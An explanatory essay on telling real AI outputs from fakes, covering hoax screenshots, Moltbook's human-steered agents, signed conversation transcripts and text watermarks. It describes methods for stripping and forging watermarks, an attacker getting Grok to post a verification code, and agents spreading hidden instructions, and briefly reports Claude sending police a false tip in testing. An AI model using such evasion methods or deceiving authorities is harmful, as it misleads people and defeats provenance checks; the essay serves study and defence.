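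A convincing fake screenshot can do an AI company as much damage as a genuine one, without any bug in the product. Companies do worry about genuine embarrassing screenshots. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) had heard that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks," bugs whose biggest risk is that someone will post a picture of the result.

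### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and users soon posted bizarre ones. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) describes one that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, which seemed to come from an old joke on Reddit, and another that recommended eating at least one rock a day, which came from the satirical site The Onion.

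An early version of the article also treated as real a fake screenshot in which Google appeared to suggest jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The newspaper published a correction on May 24, citing a Google spokeswoman who said the result was fake and had never appeared. The corrected article still relies on "screenshots posted to X" for its claim that an overview had called Barack Obama the first Muslim president.

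Google later described "a very large number of faked screenshots." It said the dangerous results circulating about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression had never appeared. It also admitted that other bad overviews were real, including the one about eating rocks. Hardly anyone had written seriously about that subject, and a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* had independently confirmed the rock advice.

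Readers couldn't have told the real answers from the fakes by how silly they sounded. Checking an overview's links wouldn't have settled it either, because genuine overviews often cite pages that don't support them. In an analysis for The New York Times that the Miami Herald carried in April 2026, more than half of the accurate answers linked to websites that didn't fully support them.

Platformer thought the fakes hardly mattered, since a search engine that recommends eating rocks makes nearly any screenshot believable. That explains why people fell for them, but it still matters which screenshots were real. Recommending glue on pizza is an embarrassing mistake that most people would laugh at. Encouraging suicide would be a much more serious failure, and Google says that never happened.

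### An error message from a "Russian troll"

On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from ChatGPT. The message appeared to show that a Russian-speaking operator had run out of credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. To many readers, the post looked like a propaganda bot exposing itself by accident.

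OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that the message didn't come from the company's models and that someone had apparently written it by hand. The message imitated JSON but wasn't valid JSON, and it got the model's name wrong. Anyone with some technical knowledge could check both errors in the picture. The errors aren't quite conclusive, because a badly written program between OpenAI and X could have garbled a real message. OpenAI also had better evidence, because it had found the account that supplied text for the same X user.

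Readers were right that the account posted AI-written text, but wrong about who ran it and why. The operator used OpenAI's models to write replies on X and mainly instructed them to be argumentative. The replies covered subjects from fantasy games and motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. One also contained an insult about another user's intelligence that the models hadn't written. OpenAI thinks the operator was probably in the United States.

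According to one screenshot, the original post had only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far, the story reached LinkedIn and Reddit, and journalists asked about it. Removing the original would have made little difference, because nearly everyone saw it through someone else's post. OpenAI banned the operator's account, and X suspended the account that posted the message.

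### A ban notice from Claude

In January 2026, a viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a Claude user and reported him to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reports that the company denied this and that the message shown in the post wasn't real. The evidence that the image is fake is mostly Anthropic's word, whereas outsiders could see the faulty code in the case of the troll message.

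The claim was plausible because Anthropic does ban people. Anthropic says it received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or roughly 3%. It also reports some material in child safety cases, so a notice that mentioned the authorities would have seemed possible.

Three months after the January fake, a similar complaint turned out to be true, so not every such screenshot can be dismissed as fabricated. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, posted a screenshot after Anthropic suspended more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts. According to NDTV, the notice didn't specify which terms the company had broken, and Anthropic later restored access and called the suspension a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) lists the suspension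 as a mistake by automated safeguards.

Even the part about the authorities later seemed less far-fetched. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes an Anthropic report that Claude had sent police a false tip during testing. This is a good reason not to reject a screenshot just because its content sounds absurd, though it doesn't make the January image more likely to be genuine.

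### People behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a user's behalf. The agents, which run on free software called OpenClaw, posted about machine consciousness, founded a joke religion called Crustafarianism and discussed how to talk without humans listening. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

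People could post on Moltbook too. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or from a person using a simple program. The site's database, which contained every agent's credentials, was also open to anyone on the internet, so an outsider could post as any agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by altering one. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, and the site closed the last gap a little over three hours later.

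A genuine screenshot of a Moltbook post from before the fix is therefore weak evidence of what the named agent wrote, because someone else could have posted or rewritten it. Wiz says the open database raises questions about everything on the site during that period.

The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, concluded from this that most of the agents were not autonomous. The ratio doesn't show that, because one person can set up 88 programs and leave them running, but would hardly have time to write all their posts by hand. It does show that the number of agents was a poor measure of how many people were interested. Many agents were also inactive; *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) later counted only 184,909 active ones.

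The site's check on ownership was also weak. Owners claim an agent by posting a code from Moltbook on another social media account. Field (2026) reports in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly got Grok to post such a code on X, which gave him a verified Grok account on Moltbook. The attack on Bankrbot three months later exploited the same weakness.

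### Fake posts and posts by people

Some famous Moltbook screenshots showed posts that weren't on the site. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist." Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes other fakes, including a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details.

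In these reports, "fake" could mean that nobody had posted the text, that a person posing as a bot had posted it, or that a person had told a bot what to write. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as finding that a human had written the post Karpathy shared. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes a more general passage in which the magazine attributes many viral comments to people posing as bots and calls even the bots' own posts "more puppetry than autonomy."

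That last description is a little overstated. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent follows files where its owner sets its beliefs, personality and posting rules, but that some owners probably leave it a lot of freedom. An owner who writes "be curious about philosophy" has much less influence on a post about consciousness than one who dictates it. Many posts also appear to have really come from models. Platformer notes that the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and got posts much like the others, and that Claude models tend to drift toward discussing consciousness when they talk to each other.

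### How much did people write?

No study has measured the share of Moltbook posts that people wrote themselves. The closest attempt, by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looks at when agents posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly evenly. An owner who steps in to prompt it disturbs the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

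CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. An earlier draft, dated five days before, used the same limits and got quite different results:

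| Estimate | Agents covered | Human influence | Autonomous | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, February 7 | 7,807 with at least three posts | 36.8% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Li, February 12 | 9,838 with at least five posts | 54.8% | 15.3% | 29.9% |

Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving out the timing of comments. The change still shows how much the estimate depends on such choices. The later version also excludes 82% of the agents in the data because they posted fewer than five times.

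Uneven timing is also only indirect evidence that a person was involved. An agent running on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid, which leaves an irregular gap between posts. Even when a person did prompt the agent, the wording may be entirely the model's. Conversely, someone could type posts by hand and schedule them every four hours, and Li's method would count them as autonomous.

Li's main check on the method has problems too. Moltbook shut down after the security breach, and every agent needed new credentials to return. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, but elsewhere writes that automated agents resumed before people did. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. In the first draft, Li supported the method with the finding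 that promotional content was more common among irregular posters, but in the second, Li found no significant link between content and timing.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that people steered about 15% to 20% of active posters to some degree and that most agents were fully autonomous. The study first removed a large amount of cryptocurrency spam, leaving 4,217 agents, and based its estimate on their posting patterns and what their profiles disclosed. Owners who wanted to pass as bots probably wouldn't have disclosed it, so the estimate may be too low.

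*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) doesn't estimate the human share, because Moltbook doesn't verify who or what is behind an agent. That seems the most sensible position. O'Reilly told Field that the share was "close to impossible to measure," since the site receives only finished text and can't detect what produced it. Li's evidence about the famous posts is somewhat more useful. None of the six viral themes in Li's study began with a clearly autonomous agent, although that doesn't prove that a person started each one.

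### Trying it yourself

In 2024, Google advised anyone who saw a suspicious AI overview to run the search themselves. This works well when a product gives nearly the same answer every time. But a language model picks its words partly by chance, so repeating the search may not reproduce an answer it really gave.

Suppose an answer appears with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, someone needs

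*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

attempts. If the answer appears 1% of the time, the formula gives 298.1, which means 299 attempts.

| How often the answer appears | Chance of seeing it in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A journalist who tries 20 times to reproduce an answer from a screenshot can learn whether the answer is common, but not reliably whether it ever happens. Suppose the journalist initially thinks the screenshot is equally likely to be real or fake, and that if it is real, the model would give that answer 1% of the time. After 20 failures, the chance that the screenshot is real falls only from 50% to 45%.

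Popular products make this worse. If a million people ask the same question and one answer in 100,000 is terrible, about ten people will get a terrible answer. Each of them can post a genuine screenshot, but a skeptic would need about 300,000 attempts to have a good chance of getting one.

The calculation also holds only if nothing has changed since the screenshot was taken. Google gave its advice in the same post that announced more than a dozen technical improvements meant to stop the real mistakes from coming back. Platformer found that the rock advice had already disappeared by publication. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) tested the six searches that Google had used to demonstrate the feature, and only one still produced an overview.

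A system prompt, custom instructions, saved memories or earlier messages may have shaped a chatbot's original answer, and the company may since have replaced the model. In any of these cases, even thousands of attempts on a new account might not reproduce the answer.

A successful attempt is much more informative. It shows that the product can give such an answer, which is usually what the public needs to know. It doesn't show that the original screenshot is genuine, because a forger could have guessed what the model might write.

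### When a company calls a real answer fake

Because fakes are common, a company can dismiss a real failure by suggesting that it was faked. In Google's first response to the bad overviews, its spokeswoman mentioned examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce." An answer that Google couldn't reproduce may still be real, but readers could easily assume that it was doctored too. Google's later post was better because it named specific subjects on which the results had never appeared and admitted specific mistakes.

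Its denials still depended on records that outsiders couldn't see. The New York Times had little choice but to rely on a spokeswoman for its correction, and nothing suggests she was wrong. But a newspaper should attribute such a finding to the company, as the Times did, instead of presenting it as independently verified.

Denials of a failure can also be faked. Somebody other than Anthropic wrote the fake Claude Code statement, which dismissed a real leak in the company's name. A journalist who receives a picture of a denial should check it as carefully as the picture it is meant to refute.

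### What journalists and companies can check

Journalists can start by looking for the original post, as Stewart did with Moltbook. They can search for earlier or longer copies of the image and ask who would profit from the story. They can also compare the message with real ones from the same product, a comparison that exposed the troll hoax. A user who claims to have received a strange answer can reload the page, which would remove any changes made only in the browser, and then show a reporter the conversation in the app. A live demonstration is harder to fake than a picture, but it can still be faked.

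These checks take time, and an honest user may refuse some of them. Someone who got a dangerous answer about depression may not want a reporter to read the rest of the chat, so a refusal is weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. If a newsroom can't check a screenshot before publishing, it should at least say that it hasn't seen the conversation, ask the model the same question several times, and report how many attempts it made.

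A company can search its records for the exact text in a screenshot. It should then say whether it found no such answer, no longer has the relevant records or couldn't reproduce the result. "We found no record" means little if the company deletes chats after a few days, as privacy-conscious users may want it to. Searching millions of private conversations to answer a post on X is also intrusive. The company could instead ask the user for permission and the approximate time of the chat, and search only that account.

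A company can make fake notices, such as fake bans, easier to refute by publishing the wording it uses for real ones and letting users see their account status after they log in. The account page is the better safeguard, because scammers could copy the published wording into phishing emails but can't change the page without access to the account.

Sites like Moltbook have a harder problem, because even a genuine post doesn't show whether a model wrote it. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around Moltbook's verification of agents to spread spam and hidden instructions. Stricter limits on how many agents one person can register would reduce fake crowds, but wouldn't stop someone from posing as an AI in a single convincing post. They would also make it somewhat harder for researchers to run large experiments.

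## Proving what a model said

An AI company can search its logs for a disputed quotation, but outsiders have to trust its answer. Digital signatures would let outsiders verify that a particular system produced a particular text. Several companies already watermark their models' text, but a watermark gives only statistical evidence that a model was involved, and editing can remove it. Neither a signature nor a watermark shows whether a user told the model what to write.

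### Logs that each side has reason to doubt

A provider's log can record the user's message, the reply, the time and the model that answered, as well as things a screenshot leaves out, such as the system message. Police and courts already use chat records. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the criminal case United States v. Rinderknecht, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. It also cites Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs submitted conversations as evidence of a defective product. According to the paper, the authenticity of such records rests on seized devices, the parties' admissions, or the assumption that nobody has changed the company's logs.

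The company controls those logs and often has a stake in the dispute. It could alter an entry, and its records may be incomplete without any bad intent, as when the website plugins' logs omitted forged messages. Users' copies are no more reliable, because users can edit an exported chat before showing it to anyone.

European rules don't require companies to keep such logs. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content treats logging as better suited to text than to images or audio, but not sufficient on its own. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that logging is optional in the final version, published in June.

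### Hashes and signatures

The two sides don't have to trust each other's records if they commit to the same record during the conversation. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

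A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key, and the check fails if the signed content has changed. If a company signs a conversation's hash today, it can't plausibly deny tomorrow that it confirmed that text. (Outsiders do need to be sure that the public key really belongs to the company.)

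In a hash chain, each message's hash also depends on the hash before it. A deliberately crude hash function shows the effect. Add up the positions of the message's letters in the alphabet, add seven times the previous hash, and keep the last three digits:

| Message | Sum of letters | Original hash | Hash if the answer says "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your favorite color? | 318 | 318 | 318 |
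| My favorite color is green. | 274 (285 with "orange") | 500 | 511 |
| Why green? | 105 | 605 | 682 |

The third message is the same in both versions, but its hash changes from 605 to 682 because it includes the hash of the altered answer. A forger can recalculate the whole chain, but it will then end in 682, and the company signed 605. One signature on the last hash therefore protects all the messages and their order. This toy function would be useless in practice because any anagram of a message has the same sum, a weakness SHA-256 does not have.

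A Merkle tree is better suited than a chain to proving that a single item belongs to a large collection. The software hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With 1,024 items, this pairing takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To prove that one item is in the tree, someone supplies the item and the hash it was paired with in each round, for a total of ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The verifier combines them in order and checks that the result matches the signed root, without seeing any of the other 1,023 items.

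### A signed record of an entire account

Xing and colleagues combine these tools in a design called Verifiable Conversation Transcript, published in June 2026. Its basic unit is a question together with its answer. Each pair gets a hash, where ∥ means joining pieces of data together:

*h* = Hash(previous *h* ∥ question ∥ answer ∥ model settings ∥ file information ∥ time)

When a user rewords an old question or asks for a new answer, the resulting question and answer start a new branch of the conversation, and the old branch remains. The last hash of each branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the roots of all conversations go into another tree for the account. After every change, the user's device checks that the new account root follows correctly from the previous one. The user and the company then sign the new root.

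From then on, neither the user nor the company can rewrite the record alone, because neither ever receives the other's private key. The device keeps only the latest signed root, so the company still stores the conversations, and the signatures can't restore any text it loses. The design also has no operation for rewriting the model's answer, so an app with an edit button like Character.AI's would have to add one.

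The threat model covers dishonesty by both users and the company. A user might frame the company by inventing context or quoting selectively, or deny a conversation they had confirmed. The company might alter old records, show different histories on a user's phone and laptop, or change an excerpt while creating a share link.

To catch a company that shows a user's devices different histories, the devices first synchronize and then compare their signed roots. If the roots still differ, the user has evidence against the company. But the check that Xing and colleagues offer outside auditors accepts any two different roots with valid signatures as proof of deception. An account gets a new signed root after every message even when the company is honest, so a user could falsely accuse the company by submitting yesterday's root and today's. An auditor would also have to check that neither root is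 an older version of the other.

The threat model allows both sides to break the rules, but according to the paper's discussion of limitations, the security analysis assumes that both follow them. The analysis also excludes collusion. A company and a cooperative user could sign a flattering conversation that never took place, and an outsider would find nothing wrong with it. The design also doesn't cover what happens after someone steals a user's key.

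The computing cost is low. Xing and colleagues built a prototype in Python and ran each test 50 times on an ordinary laptop processor:

| Account | Adding or deleting something | Merging changes from several devices | Checking a shared excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty, very short messages | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms | 0.17 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short messages | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms | 0.24 ms |
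| 20 conversations, realistic messages | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms | 1.52 ms |
| 100 conversations, very short messages | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms | About 0.24 ms |

These times leave out the network, disk storage and the model itself. Even 58 milliseconds would be hard to notice when a chatbot may take seconds to answer, but a company with millions of users would have to pay for all that computing.

The signatures and hashes added roughly 209 bytes to each exchange, whatever its length. For realistic messages, assumed to be long exchanges of about 21 kilobytes each, this increased storage by 0.9%. For an exchange of 2,000 bytes, the increase would be about 10%. This is still small, but the records accumulate, and the test didn't cover years of use.

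### What a signed excerpt can hide

To share part of a conversation, a user selects some question-and-answer pairs. The user's device checks that they belong to the signed account, and the company arranges them in a new hash chain. Both sides sign the end of that chain. The recipient can then verify the excerpt without trusting the company's website, and it stays valid even if the user later deletes the original conversation.

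Because each answer stays attached to its question, a user can't share a dictated sentence without the message directly before it. This improves on ChatGPT's option to share a single reply. But the new chain has no link to anything the user left out. Someone could tell the model that its favorite color for the rest of the chat is green, then ask what its favorite color is, and share only the second exchange with both signatures still valid.

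The user could also ask for 20 answers to the same question and share the worst. If the model gives a terrible answer 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts is 64%. The full record would contain all 20 answers, but the shared excerpt would show only one.

Recipients can detect omissions, as Xing and colleagues say, but only if someone removes a pair from the excerpt after both sides have signed it. A label such as "exchange 2 of 12, one of 20 answers" would show recipients how much is missing without revealing any private text.

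Even a complete transcript might not be enough, because the design's list of fields for each exchange has no separate place for a system prompt, custom instructions or saved memories. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for model APIs, comes closer to covering them because it signs the link between a request and its output, and a request to a stateless API includes the system message. *AEX* also states that its signatures don't prove that the answer is true or that the provider used a particular version of the model.

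### Proof without the company's cooperation

If a company doesn't sign its model's replies, a user can't prove to others what the model said just by recording an ordinary encrypted web connection. The user's browser can tell that a reply came from the real site, but the browser and the site share the session's encryption keys, so the user could invent a reply and encrypt it just as correctly.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a way around this using a third party called a notary. The user's software and the notary set up the connection to the site together, and neither can complete it alone. Only the user can read what the site sends. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the session. The user can then reveal selected parts, and anyone can check them against the notary's signature and the site's public key.

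*Binding Agent ID* (2025) outlines a related method that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The software proves that a reply from a server such as OpenAI's contained certain text, and keeps the rest of the reply and the session keys secret. This protects privacy well, but the user and the server have the same session keys, so something still has to stop the user from encrypting an invented reply with them. In the notary method, the notary does that, so outsiders have to trust it not to help the user cheat.

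Both methods prove what a site sent, which isn't always what a model wrote. If a user had edited a character's reply on Character.AI and then reloaded the chat, the site would have sent the edited words. The user could then reveal the reply while keeping the "edited" label hidden.

### How text watermarks work

A signature has to accompany the text as extra data, but a watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. When several words would work equally well, a secret key influences which one the model picks. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, gives an example from Xiang Li, the first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark, textGrain. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance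 of "warm" is still 50%, but someone with the right key can tell which word was made more likely.

A simple detector would count how many of the *n* choices in a text match the favored word. Without a watermark, about half should match by chance. If *k* of them match, the detector can calculate

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

With 70 matches in 100 choices, *z* is 4, and chance would produce at least that many matches in only about one in 25,000 texts. With ten choices, chance would produce seven or more matches 17% of the time. A watermark is therefore weak evidence about a one-line quotation, which is what people usually put in a screenshot. Real detectors use more complicated scores, and most choices are less evenly balanced than the ones in this example.

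Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can recognize the game afterwards. The method works only when the model has a real choice between words. After "2 + 2 =", the model has only one good option, so the watermark can't influence which word it picks.

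A watermark can help show who chose a text's words, but not who decided what the text should say. OpenAI warns that the watermark may not be detectable when a model reproduces supplied text unchanged, so an insult dictated in an echo request could carry a valid signature but no detectable watermark. According to Anthropic, a translation does carry a watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. An apology like Grok's would also carry one if a watermarked model wrote it on request.

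### Removing a watermark

In OpenAI's tests, the textGrain detector recognized about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. In another test, replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At the normal watermark strength, OpenAI detected 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, though it can strengthen the watermark for languages with low detection rates.

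SynthID did better in *Vaporizer* (2026), where the most effective attack, an automatic paraphraser, removed the watermark from only 14% of samples. More specialized attacks are stronger. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes work by Diaa and colleagues, who trained open-weight models to paraphrase text so that it evaded every watermark they tested, with almost no loss of quality and no need to query a detector. According to CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Meyer says he objects to how Claude's text is watermarked and isn't trying to enable fraud.

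A missing watermark is weak evidence that a quotation is fake. The text may be too short, someone may have edited it, or the model may not have had a watermark at the time.

### Forging a watermark

Forgery is the greater danger for someone verifying a quotation, because it can make a person's text look like a model's. *MarkSec* (2026) calls this spoofing and explains that an attacker usually has to learn part of the hidden pattern first. The attacker collects watermarked text, finds out which words the key seems to favor, and writes with those words.

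*DITTO* (2025) copies a watermark without explicitly working out its pattern, by training a new model on text from the watermarked one. The new model picks up the watermark along with the writing style, so an attacker could use it to write fake news that a detector would attribute to a trusted system like ChatGPT. *RLSpoofer* (2026) instead trains a paraphraser on a limited number of human passages paired with watermarked rewrites. The paraphraser learns to reword human text so that the detector classifies it as watermarked, while preserving most of the meaning.

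How well forgery works depends on the watermark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) tested attackers who knew how each watermark worked but didn't have its key. Attempts to forge SynthID scored only 0.06 and 0.09 out of 1 on two models, while the best attacks removed about two-thirds of its signal. This suggests that SynthID, the method Google and Anthropic use, is more vulnerable to erasure than to forgery, at least by attackers of this kind.

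The easiest forgery requires no knowledge of the watermark's pattern. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes how Pang and colleagues changed a few words of watermarked text or inserted hate speech into it. The meaning changed completely, but the detector still found the watermark. Someone could add "not" to a long answer about which mushrooms are safe to eat, and the detector would still attribute it to the model.

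Designers can't easily prevent this, because people also want watermarks to survive small edits. Some researchers are trying to tie the watermark to the meaning of the text, so that it survives the substitution of a synonym but not an edit that reverses the meaning. A signature avoids this problem because any change invalidates it. It is therefore much better for checking an exact quotation, but useless for text in which an editor has corrected the spelling.

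### What companies use in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a way that software can detect. The rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the code of practice, according to Information Age. The code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

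Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support its watermark, including all the current ones. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the randomness settings. Google's position was harder to establish because, in the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, one reply said that text from the Gemini API had no watermark and a later reply corrected this.

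| Company | Which text carries a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations, including regulators, news media and researchers, and some businesses checking their own text |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's text in the EU; API text anywhere in the world if the customer turns it on | Approved research and academic institutions |
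| Google | Text from the Gemini API and AI Studio | Nobody outside Google through a public tool |

Ordinary readers therefore can't check a suspicious quotation themselves. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* advertises a public detector, but it accepts only images, video and audio. OpenAI's access rules are also narrower than the code seems to intend, since Freshfields lists news media and fact-checkers among those guaranteed free access.

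Pang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can get a detector's score for each sentence can use those scores to learn the watermark, which is a reason to limit access to the detector. But if only a few institutions can run the check, everyone else has to trust their answer.

Each detector also recognizes only its own company's watermark. T. J. Thomson, a digital media researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age that verification will remain "a piecemeal and fraught activity" until tools work across platforms. Under the code, companies must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared service.

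### A valid signature on a dictated sentence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to repeat "I despise gardeners," and the company signs the exchange. Anyone who sees the whole exchange will understand that the user wrote the sentence. But if the user can show the answer alone with a valid signature, it is more damaging than a screenshot, because the company can't dismiss it as fake when its own signature confirms that its system produced those words.

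At best, a valid signature proves that a system produced certain words in a certain context. It doesn't show that the words were the model's own view. A web proof has the same limit, and a watermark proves less, because the detector has neither the context nor the exact original wording. Even with the whole context, readers have to judge whether the user asked for an opinion or dictated one. A signed answer may also be one that the model would hardly ever repeat.

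A company that signs its model's answers should sign each answer only together with the request that produced it. The signed record should also include any system prompt, or at least a notice that there was one. A business that wants to keep its system prompt secret could publish only the prompt's hash. A court could later order the business to produce the prompt and check it against the hash, though ordinary readers couldn't tell from the hash what the prompt says.

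### The cost of signing everything

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs. If someone leaks such a conversation today, the user can say it's fake, and outsiders often can't prove otherwise. If every message were signed, a thief could prove the conversation was real. That would make blackmail easier and help an abusive partner or an employer who got hold of someone's chats. Some secure messaging systems deliberately avoid this kind of proof. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that tradition but want neither side to be able to deny a conversation it has confirmed.

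When a chat is deleted in this design, the company hides or removes the text as the law requires, but keeps a hash of the conversation and the time of deletion. The hash doesn't reveal the words, but anyone who saved a copy with its proofs could still show that it was genuine. An excerpt the user had already shared would also remain valid permanently.

Companies could sign conversations only when users ask. This would protect most private chats and still help a journalist who wants to document a strange answer. It would help less when nobody realizes at the time that a conversation will matter. Sewell Setzer's mother, for example, learned about his chats only after his death.

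A company could instead sign the hash of every conversation but release the signature only to the user or under a court order. A thief who copied the text would have no proof that it was genuine, but a family or a court could still obtain that proof. The company could refuse to release the signature for a conversation that would embarrass it, so the user would need a right to demand the signature, or an independent organization would have to keep the signed hashes.
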